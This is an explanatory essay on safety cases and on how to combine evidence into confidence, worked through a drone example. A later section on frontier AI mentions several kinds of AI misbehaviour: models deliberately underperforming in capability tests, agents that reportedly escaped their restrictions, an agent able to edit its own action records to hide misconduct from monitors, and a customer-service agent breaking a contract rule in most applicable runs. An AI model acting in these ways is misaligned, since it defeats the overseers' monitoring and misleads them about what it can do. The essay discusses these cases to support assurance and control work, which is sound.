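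| The monitor detects known obstacles early enough and the recovery works | Detection tests and staged rescues | They cover every listed obstacle in every listed kind of light | The list is complete, and staged approaches resemble real ones |
| The network learned from suitable data | Training records | They show enough correctly labelled examples of each listed situation | The list is complete, and the records are honest |
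| The network responds to obstacles and not to shadows or backgrounds | Internal inspection | Removing the obstacle signal stops the network from turning away | The researchers found the right signal and thought of the other likely cues |
| Unforeseen causes rarely lead to a collision | Flight hours | A collision from any cause would appear in the record | The drone stays the same, reports are complete, and future sites resemble past ones |

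The subclaims about the network's data and internal signals are reasons to expect that a rate measured in trials, such as one rescue in 100 flight hours, will also hold at new sites, but they don't produce a rate themselves.

If the network needs a rescue once every 100 hours and one rescue in 1,000 fails, known obstacles alone cause one collision in 100,000 hours, which uses up the whole limit. The manufacturer could instead aim for fewer than one failure in 2,000 rescues, leaving half the limit for unforeseen causes. To show that it had met this target, it would need about 6,000 staged rescues without a failure, which would take 200 hours at one every two minutes.

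Flight hours have to cover the other half. To show with 95% confidence that unforeseen causes produce less than one collision in 200,000 hours, the fleet would have to fly about 600,000 hours without such a collision. This is twice the flying needed to support the top claim directly, so dividing the claim this way makes the manufacturer's task harder.

The flight record makes more sense as a second leg for the top claim, since 300,000 collision-free hours put an upper bound on the rate of collisions from all causes together. The other evidence forms the first leg. If that evidence justifies a 90% belief that the collision rate is at most a tenth of the limit, the conservative calculation for service records requires only 83,000 hours. This saves the manufacturer flying time, but the flight record no longer supports the claim independently of the first leg.

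### Assumptions that several parts share

Suppose nobody listed the thin wires that hold up a temporary mast beside a bridge. The training data would contain too few of them, the detection tests would leave them out, and researchers would not use them when inspecting the network. All three pieces of evidence would share this gap, yet each would still look satisfactory. Flight hours could reveal it only if the fleet visited bridges with such masts.

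The training records, the inspection and the flight hours also depend on the network under assessment being the one that flies. All five parts depend on customers staying within the operating domain, so if an operator begins flying at dusk, all the evidence becomes weaker at once.

Backup equipment can have the same weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. It also describes systems that fail even though engineers have verified each part, because the parts rely on incompatible assumptions. For the drone, one team might prove that braking works with a delay of 0.2 seconds, while another improves detection by averaging readings, which takes 0.3 seconds. Both teams would be right about their own part, but by the earlier calculation the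 drone would hit a pylon at 3.2 m/s. An assurance case helps only if somebody compares the assumptions on its different branches.

A monitor can check some assumptions during flight. Rushby preferred monitoring assumptions to monitoring detailed requirements, because a system can be in serious trouble without violating any single requirement. The drone could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes. If it achieved only 4 m/s², the monitor could reduce the permitted speed before an emergency occurred.

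Such a check can also be wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the aircraft's fault-detection system classified a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover from a major upset.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason why a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail to support its claim. A video of the drone hitting a cable that its sensor should have detected counts directly against a subclaim. Finding that test images came from the same flights as training images casts doubt on the test results. Evidence can also be accurate but insufficient, for example when all the flight hours were flown in summer but the claim covers the whole year.

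The manufacturer can answer a defeater by gathering new evidence, changing the drone or narrowing the claim. It can also accept the doubt and record why the remaining risk is tolerable. It could answer the objection about summer with winter flights, or with a licence that allows the drone to fly only in summer.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this search central to Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. They restrict arguments to five kinds of step:

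- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "avoids obstacles safely" with a collision rate.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as moving from the network on the drone to the uncompressed network in the laboratory.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, for example by cause of collision.
- **Calculation** derives one quantity from others, such as a collision rate from the number of rescues and the share that fail.
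- **Evidence incorporation** connects a measurement or proof to the narrow claim it directly supports.

Each step needs a side-claim that justifies it. For example, dividing collisions by cause requires the side-claim that the listed causes cover every collision, and substituting one network for another requires evidence that they behave alike. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and the side-claim together to guarantee the claim above, as in a logical proof, wherever possible. Reviewers can then direct their doubts at particular statements instead of at a general impression that the evidence is probably enough.

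They also want reviewers to accept a case only when a thorough search has left no credible doubt that could change the decision. This standard is demanding, but people still have to judge whether the search was thorough. Reviewers who have never heard of temporary masts could honestly conclude that they had considered everything.

Software can find some missing assumptions. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped, and the crew landed in Amsterdam after finding some tanks critically low on fuel. The aircraft gave control to whichever of its two fuel computers seemed healthier, but that one could not send commands. The backup systems did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed.

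Rushby modelled one part of this design, a pair of processors that check each other, and used an automatic solver to search for cases in which the pair would fail. The solver could not verify the design until he added three assumptions, including that two faulty processors would produce different outputs. The drone's manufacturer would need the same assumption if it used two processors to calculate the braking distance. If both used the same wrong formula, their outputs would match and raise no alarm. Engineers can use a solver to show that the argument needs the assumption, but they still have to find out whether it is true.

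### What went wrong with the Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave considered this the best chance to find the danger, and found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

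Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the general objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. Because of confirmation bias, people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, and complained that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

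Defenders of safety cases reply that reviewers must argue the opposite side. A second team could write the strongest case that the drone will collide more often than claimed, and the manufacturer would have to answer it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents called "risk cases" that would direct attention to what could go wrong.

This reply seems right but incomplete. The Nimrod already had an independent adviser, so appointing another reviewer is not enough. Reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and some reward for finding problems. They may soften their criticism if the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to hire them again.

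It is also hard to say how many flaws good reviewers would catch. Rushby reported that John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several example safety cases. This confirms that finished cases can contain flaws, but it doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many Knight missed. Researchers could measure that share by planting flaws in a case and giving it to reviewers, much as they plant faults in language models, but such experiments appear to be rare.

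Without planted flaws, an authority can roughly estimate how many flaws remain unfound by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including six of the first reviewer's 12. The second reviewer seems to catch about half of all flaws, so there are probably about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. A flaw that neither reviewer can recognise, such as the missing mast wires, would raise the true number without changing the estimate.

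### Safety cases for learning systems today

The University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies the method to trained components. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument template in GSN for the developer to complete. It was written mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment, so it would help with most of the drone's evidence about data and training, but not with a network that continues to learn.

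UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American organisation UL first issued in 2020, covers the whole system. Developers have to write a safety case, address long lists of possible hazards and obtain an independent assessment. The standard also calls for measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. For a robotaxi, one might be how often it passes a stopped school bus. The standard does not prescribe a design or an acceptable accident rate.

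More recently, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. One way is to argue that a model is unable to carry out some harmful task, which is called an inability argument. The obvious defeater is that the model may have deliberately underperformed in the tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about such cases as nascent.

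Lee and colleagues give several reasons why the older form doesn't transfer easily. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot list all the hazards during design. There may be no correct answer to judge the model against, so the argument is often that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may not have been certified either. A company may also depend on a model that another company updates without notice. If the drone's mission planner used such a model, one update could invalidate the assumption that the approved version is in use.

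One proposal is to use reusable templates that connect claims to current test results and monitoring data. This would help an assessor see which parts of the argument an update affects. But if nobody can explain why the evidence supports a claim, a template won't provide the explanation, and a company can fill in every field even when its argument is weak.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

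The guidelines ask for evidence about three safeguards:

- **Alignment training.** Developers review the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, run worst-case stress tests and track whether models recognise tests.
- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the training run, and fix the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** They measure whether monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and automatically pause a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

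The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. This protects several parts of the argument, because an agent that could edit its own record could hide misconduct from both monitoring and a later investigation.

OpenAI has also adopted something close to the reply to Leveson. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI has to begin its procedure for pausing every affected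 run.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI was describing a wider system. It listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. After deployment it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The layers are meant to back each other up, so their assumptions need to be compared in the same way as the drone's. A single configuration error that gave a model internet access and disconnected its monitor would remove two layers at once.

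Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that its outside assessments complement these safety cases. Apollo Research's four claims about subversion could serve as subclaims in such a case. The rest of OpenAI's published guidance mostly lists measures to take and people to consult, whereas an aviation case would start from a precise claim and a limit on acceptable risk. For example, a promise to test the sandbox repeatedly doesn't specify how unlikely an escape must be before training can begin.

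Aviation also gives the final decision to an authority outside the company. OpenAI, which wants to train the model, gives the vetoes to its own executives, although its board's safety committee can see the case. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. He thinks full implementation would put the company far ahead of present practice, but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

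## How much the combined evidence is worth

An authority that receives a safety case still has to decide how strongly to believe its top claim. Suppose the drone's manufacturer submits good training records, good detection tests and a favourable inspection of the network's internals. Each result makes the claimed collision rate more believable, but together they may support it much less than they seem to, because a single mistake could have made all three look good.

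The standard way to add up evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × (probability of the result if the claim is true) / (probability of the result if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. Silence from the detector described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 4.75, the number by which it multiplied the odds. An assessor with several results can multiply their likelihood ratios together if the results are independent, meaning that one result would not help predict another for someone who already knew whether the claim was true.

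### When every leg rests on the same assumption

Suppose the assessor starts at even odds that the claim is true. Each leg is certain to look favourable if the claim is true, and has a 10% chance of looking favourable if it is false. But every leg depends on the manufacturer's list of obstacles being complete, and if it is incomplete, every leg looks favourable whether or not the claim is true. The assessor thinks the list is 90% likely to be complete and, for simplicity, treats this as independent of whether the claim is true.

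When the claim is false, a single leg therefore looks favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, which raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 84%. With n legs, the probability that all of them look favourable for a false claim is 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1, so the confidence is

1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Favourable legs | Confidence with the shared assumption | Confidence if the assessor wrongly treats the legs as independent |
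|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 91% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 91% | More than 99.9999% |

Adding legs cannot raise the confidence above 91%, because the list has a 10% chance of being incomplete, in which case the results mean nothing. An assessor who multiplies the ratios wrongly counts that 10% separately for each leg, as if each had its own list. A long run of favourable results also raises the probability that the list is incomplete from 10% to 18%, because such results are certain if the list is incomplete but not if it is complete.

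It is generous to assume that the list has nothing to do with the drone's safety, because a manufacturer that overlooked a kind of cable has probably also built a drone that hits it. If an incomplete list reduced the probability of the claim from 50% to 20%, the ceiling would fall to about 85%.

Checking the list raises the ceiling, so if a survey of inspection sites convinced the assessor that the list was 99% likely to be complete, the ceiling would be 99%. Evidence that doesn't depend on the list also helps. A drone can hit an obstacle that nobody listed, so a flight record can count against the claim even when the list is incomplete. If a false claim has a 10% chance of producing a good flight record, whether or not the list is complete, adding that record to two legs that share the list raises confidence from 90% to 99%, while adding a third leg that shares the list would raise it by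 less than one percentage point.

An assessor who started at 90% confidence instead of 50% could also reach at most about 99%, but the extra confidence would come from the starting belief, not the evidence.

### When a second leg lowers confidence

Engineers hoped that diverse arguments would work like backup equipment. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested supporting a claim with two arguments, or "legs", one based on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this pair in a simplified model. The two legs supported the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act).

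The value of the proof depends on the specification being right, and the value of the tests depends on the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the system passed each test. A mistake in the specification is likely to lead to a mistake in the oracle, so doubts about the proof and the tests are linked. Littlewood and Wright represented these links in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. They examined the case in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. Even for this small model, an expert has to supply 12 numbers.

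In a reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt left after testing by two thirds. But if independence is as rare among arguments as it is among backup systems, Littlewood and Wright would distrust anyone who claimed 99% confidence from two arguments that each justify 90%, because that figure assumes the arguments are independent.

They also found that an entirely supportive second leg can lower confidence. Suppose good test results for the drone have left the assessor 85% confident in the claim, with the other 15% on the possibility that the specification omits cables. A complete specification is hard to prove, so the verifier often runs out of time even if the drone is safe. A specification without cables is so easy to prove that the verifier always succeeds.

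| Specification | Claim | Probability before the proof | Chance that the proof succeeds | Probability after it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | True | 80% | 25% | 57% |
| Complete | False | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits cables | True | 5% | 100% | 14% |
| Omits cables | False | 10% | 100% | 29% |

After the proof succeeds, confidence in the claim falls from 85% to 71%. This happens because the success raises the probability that the poor specification is in use from 15% to 43%, and the drone is less likely to be safe in that case. If the assessor knew which specification was in use, the proof could only raise confidence or leave it unchanged.

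Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts judging real systems would hold beliefs that produce this effect. Still, the example suggests that it is sensible to review the specification before counting the proof in the drone's favour.

### A second channel that may be perfect

The network and the monitor are two channels, either of which can keep the drone from hitting an obstacle. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that it is wrong to multiply the channels' failure probabilities, because we can't assume that they fail independently. For example, the same thin cable may cause both to fail.

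Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that engineers can use. Their channel A is complicated and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ (probability that A fails on it) × (probability that B is imperfect)

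The two channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, and in the worst case an imperfect B fails whenever A does. It is legitimate to multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is imperfect because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Someone who already knows both probabilities learns nothing about whether B is perfect from A's failure on a particular demand.

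Suppose the drone approaches ten obstacles an hour and its network fails to avoid one in 1,000, which gives the earlier figure of one rescue in 100 hours. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor and braking system are imperfect, both channels fail on at most one approach in 100,000, or once in 10,000 hours. This bound is ten times the claimed limit, so the manufacturer would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to 0.1%.

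This bound is an average over what the assessor considers possible. There is a 99% chance that the monitor prevents every such collision and a 1% chance that the whole fleet has a faulty design and collides as often as once in 100 hours. The assessor can therefore be 99% confident that the collision rate is below the limit, even though the average rate is ten times the limit. An authority needs to decide whether to control the average rate or the probability that the rate exceeds the limit.

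The result is attractive for agents that learn because only the simple channel needs to have a chance of being perfect. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, had already suggested to an aviation conference that confidence in verification could multiply a reliability estimate for adaptive systems. But perfection is hard to achieve when the monitor's sensor can miss a cable and the drone may have nowhere safe to go.

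The two probabilities are also only estimates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, describe the bound as holding at the "aleatory" level, where the only uncertainty is chance in the world. An assessor who is unsure of the two probabilities may have the same reason to doubt both. Suppose again that the obstacle list is 90% likely to be complete. If it is, the network fails on one approach in 2,000 and the monitor has a 0.5% chance of being imperfect. If it isn't, both figures are 11 times higher. On average, the network still fails on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor still has a 1% chance of being imperfect. But the average of the product is 3.25 in 100,000, more than three times the 1 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying the averages.

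### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

An assessor who has seen a component pass 50 trials and fail 50 might give it a 50% chance of passing the next, but an assessor who knows nothing about it might give the same estimate. Some methods record more than one number to distinguish these two cases.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor assign part of their belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose an assessor assigns 0.6 to "the sensor detected a cable", 0.1 to "it detected a shadow" and 0.3 to "it could be either". The belief that it was a cable is 0.6. The plausibility that it was a cable is 0.9, which is one minus the belief that it was a shadow. The gap of 0.3 between belief and plausibility represents the assessor's ignorance.

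Subjective logic, a related method, describes an opinion about a claim by its belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give formulas that turn r favourable and s unfavourable observations into an opinion:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

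After 50 passes and 50 failures, belief and disbelief are each 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. If the assessor started from a probability of 50%, the expected probability is 50% in both cases, but only the lack of observations is a reason to run more trials.

The same formulas can show how overlapping evidence affects an opinion. Suppose that researchers inspecting the drone's network check eight times whether braking depends on the cable, and all eight results are favourable. The belief is then 0.8 and the uncertainty 0.2. A second team also reports eight favourable checks. If it used different images, the assessor can add the observations together, which gives a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.11. If it repeated the checks on the same images, the assessor should average the two opinions, and the belief stays at 0.8. Subjective logic has an operation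 for each case, but the assessor has to know whether the two teams used the same images.

Conflicting evidence is harder to combine. Dempster's original rule discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up what remains. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can give absurd results. Suppose one sensor gives 0.99 to a cable and 0.01 to a bird, and another gives 0.99 to a shadow and 0.01 to a bird. The rule treats the bird as certain because it is the only possibility that both sensors support, even though each gave it only 0.01. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and the choice of rule can change the answer.

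### Tests of the methods that calculate confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; shorter version published in 2017) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposers gave a worked example with a plausible answer, but only two of the methods came with any empirical assessment.

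The two NASA researchers reproduced the examples where they could and then changed the inputs. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible answers. One of these, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, based confidence that a system was safe partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With such a method, an assessor who was almost sure that the drone's obstacle list had gaps would still calculate that the drone was probably safe.

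Averaging has similar problems. If 19 subclaims are very well supported and the twentieth is almost certainly false, the average is still high. The average can also depend on how somebody divides the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%.

Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone recommended these methods of calculating confidence for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They feared that the appearance of rigour would lead decision-makers to trust nonsense, but they did not conclude that calculating confidence is impossible.

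Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, give the most detailed reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). In their method, reviewers resolve the defeaters and check the logic before calculating confidence. An argument with a subclaim that is almost certainly false would fail the logic check, however high its average confidence. The method also multiplies the result by the confidence in each step's side-claim, such as the claim that a hazard list is complete. In the example above, 85% confidence in that claim would give 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% would give 89.9%.

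They choose the formula according to how the subclaims relate to each other. Three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% can give very different answers:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
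| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by the later confidences given the earlier successes (here 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The judgement about how the subclaims relate matters much more here than a few points of confidence in any of them. An assessor who wrongly believes that three legs are independent can turn 90% confidence into 99.7% without any new evidence.

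Doubt about independence is also hard to include correctly. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Multiplying that by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent lowers it to 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from the tests alone, even though overlap with another method does not make the tests worse. An assessor who fell back on the tests' 95% whenever independence failed would get about 99%.

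Bloomfield and Rushby have answered the counterexamples, but the call for validation still applies because their method relies on reviewers to reject weak subclaims before the calculation starts.

Arguments about frontier AI often start from much lower confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This required the company to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, update its safety case within five days and remove the system within another day. Their confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%. They expected it to be very hard to reach high confidence in claims that depend on judgements about the future, and harder still in a whole safety case.

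Herd and colleagues assign a subjective-logic opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in an argument. They give each link a rule for combining opinions, as well as opinions on how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true and if it is false. In their example, complete belief in all the evidence still gave a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, with an uncertainty of 0.14, because the links were not fully certain. With more realistic evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

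This exposes weak links that averaging tends to hide. But Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their operations require the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other, and that in real arguments they often aren't, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. They want future versions to represent shared sources explicitly. They also report that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

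### The case against a single score

Many of these methods are meant to produce a number that an assessor can compare with a threshold. Nešić (2021) describes this as treating a claim as true once the calculated belief in it is high enough. Critics object that a single number doesn't show what kind of evidence is missing.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that proofs, statistics, simulations, field observations and records of monitors intervening differ fundamentally in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". The paper recommends listing what each piece of evidence depends on and where it stops applying, so that an assessor has to renew only the evidence that a change affects.

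*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) uses a ledger to apply a similar idea. Each entry pairs a requirement for a particular version of the system with the type of evidence that would be enough to establish it. A requirement may call for a guarantee covering every run, no failures on a named set of tests, or a limit on the probability of failure. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

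Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer-service agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have overtaken that one, so the failure rates matter less than how the ledger counts the evidence. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs. A program that checked the runs against the company's rules raised the total to 391. A check on whether the agent's actions were supported by what it had been told raised it to 401, and a statistical monitor raised it to 407.

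The ledger counts the monitor and the benchmark as one piece of evidence because Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts. Both flagged the same 161 runs, whereas independent methods would have agreed on about 93. Repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent either. In 456 runs, the agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message, but these runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Treating all the runs as independent would put the rate of violations below 0.66% with 95% confidence, while counting only the tasks gives a limit of 2.6%.

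Huang also keeps evidence about different versions of a system separate. One rule forbade restoring a phone line after its contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30, including 22 that the benchmark scored as successes. A gate that blocks the agent's calls to restore such lines can guarantee that the rule holds, as long as every call passes through the gate. The ledger records this guarantee for the system with the gate and still lists the rule as broken for the system without it. An average of the two entries would not accurately describe either system.

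An authority could use the same approach for the drone in three ways:

- **Vetoes.** A video of the monitor failing to brake for a cable it should have detected would stop certification, however good the flight record was.
- **Minimum requirements for each kind of evidence.** The manufacturer might need a complete proof of the braking logic, 6,000 successful staged rescues and a set number of flight hours. Extra flight hours could not make up for a missing proof.
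- **A list of remaining doubts.** Somebody would have to accept each doubt by name, or refuse to.

Bloomfield and Rushby use such a list. They treat a doubt as significant if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and the developer then has to remove or reduce it. Smaller doubts may still add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

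Minimum requirements also have weaknesses. Choosing each minimum involves the same judgements about risk that go into a score. Three kinds of evidence can each meet their minimum while relying on the same incomplete obstacle list. A list of passes and failures also doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether to spend its money on more staged rescues or on a site survey. A score can help with that choice even if its inputs are rough, so it seems best to use scores to compare ways of improving the evidence, and vetoes and minimum requirements to decide whether to accept it.

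### Where the starting numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the figures of 90% for the obstacle list and 1% for an imperfect monitor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgement will inevitably remain important in such cases because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

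These judgements can determine most of the answer. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a Bayesian network gives 99.5% confidence in a program that has passed its tests, but their inputs already implied 98.5% before testing. An incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing, so passing only tripled the odds that the program was correct. They say they made the numbers up, and they found the exercise useful because it revealed that the test oracle was weak.

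An assessor can use calibration data to check whether to take an expert's probabilities literally. If an expert has given 90% to many claims, about nine in ten should have turned out to be true. If only seven in ten were true, the assessor might treat the expert's 90% for the obstacle list as 70%, and the ceiling in the shared-assumption example would fall from 91% to 77%. In the sandbagging game, only one of the four models that the blue team first rated above 90% was a sandbagger, although the rules encouraged high figures.

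Structured elicitation is a way of questioning experts that reduces common errors. Typically, several experts first answer alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. They then compare their reasons and answer again. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well get more weight. The drone's assessor could use a test question such as how many of the last 50 bridge surveys had found an obstacle missing from the manufacturer's list.

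An assessor should also ask the experts how the legs of evidence depend on each other. One question might be how much they would still trust the detection tests and the monitor if the obstacle list turned out to be incomplete. Without this information, the assessor can combine the estimates incorrectly even when the experts are well calibrated and their estimate for each leg is good.

Calibration can't support very high confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that an expert is wrong less than once in 1,000 times when claiming 99.9% certainty would take about 3,000 such claims, all of them correct. No engineer has judged 3,000 monitors that were later confirmed to be perfect. The drone's monitor needs a 0.1% chance of imperfection, and any expert's record is far too short to check a claim that strong.

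### The methods applied to the drone

Each method gives a different answer for the three favourable results at the start of this section. The table uses the assumptions from the shared-list example, in which one favourable result alone gives 84% confidence. For subjective logic, that figure becomes a belief of 0.84 with no disbelief.

| Method | Result for three favourable legs | What the assessor has to decide |
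|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the doubts | 99.6% | That the legs are independent |
| Bayes' rule with independent legs | 99.3% | That the legs are independent |
| Subjective logic, adding the evidence | Belief 0.94, uncertainty 0.06 | That the evidence does not overlap |
| Bayes' rule with the shared list | 90.8% | How likely the list is to be complete |
| Subjective logic, averaging the opinions | Belief 0.84, uncertainty 0.16 | That the evidence overlaps |
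| Taking the highest confidence | 84% | That the legs remove the same doubts |
| Ledger | No overall figure; the completeness of the list remains open | What evidence about the list would be enough |

Bayes' rule with the shared list describes the situation best, but only because the example gives the shared assumption and its probability. An assessor who had not noticed the list would probably have used one of the first three methods.

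This difference in confidence changes the estimated risk to people under the drone. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate overall risk by averaging the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose the drone collides once in 200,000 hours if the manufacturer's argument is right and once in 1,000 hours if it is wrong. At 99.3% confidence, the average is one collision in more than 80,000 hours. At 90.8%, it is about one in 10,000 hours, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

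More detection tests based on the same list would hardly change this figure. The manufacturer would do better to send people to 300 randomly chosen inspection sites to look for obstacles not on the list. If they found none, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one site in 100 has such an obstacle. If they found one, such as the wires of a temporary mast, the manufacturer would have to add it to the list and repeat the training, the detection tests and the inspection of the network.

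## Licences, precedent and renewal for agents that keep learning

An authority that accepts the drone's safety case still has to decide where the drone may fly, for how long, and what should happen when the manufacturer replaces the network. It can put these decisions into a licence, then widen, narrow or withdraw the licence as the evidence changes.

### Permission that grows with the evidence

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed that an authority should license a system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, developed the proposal for the Air Force. Each part of the licence is supported by a dependability case, which extends a safety case to properties such as security and mission performance.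 The proposal requires enough assurance for the purpose rather than proof beyond all doubt.

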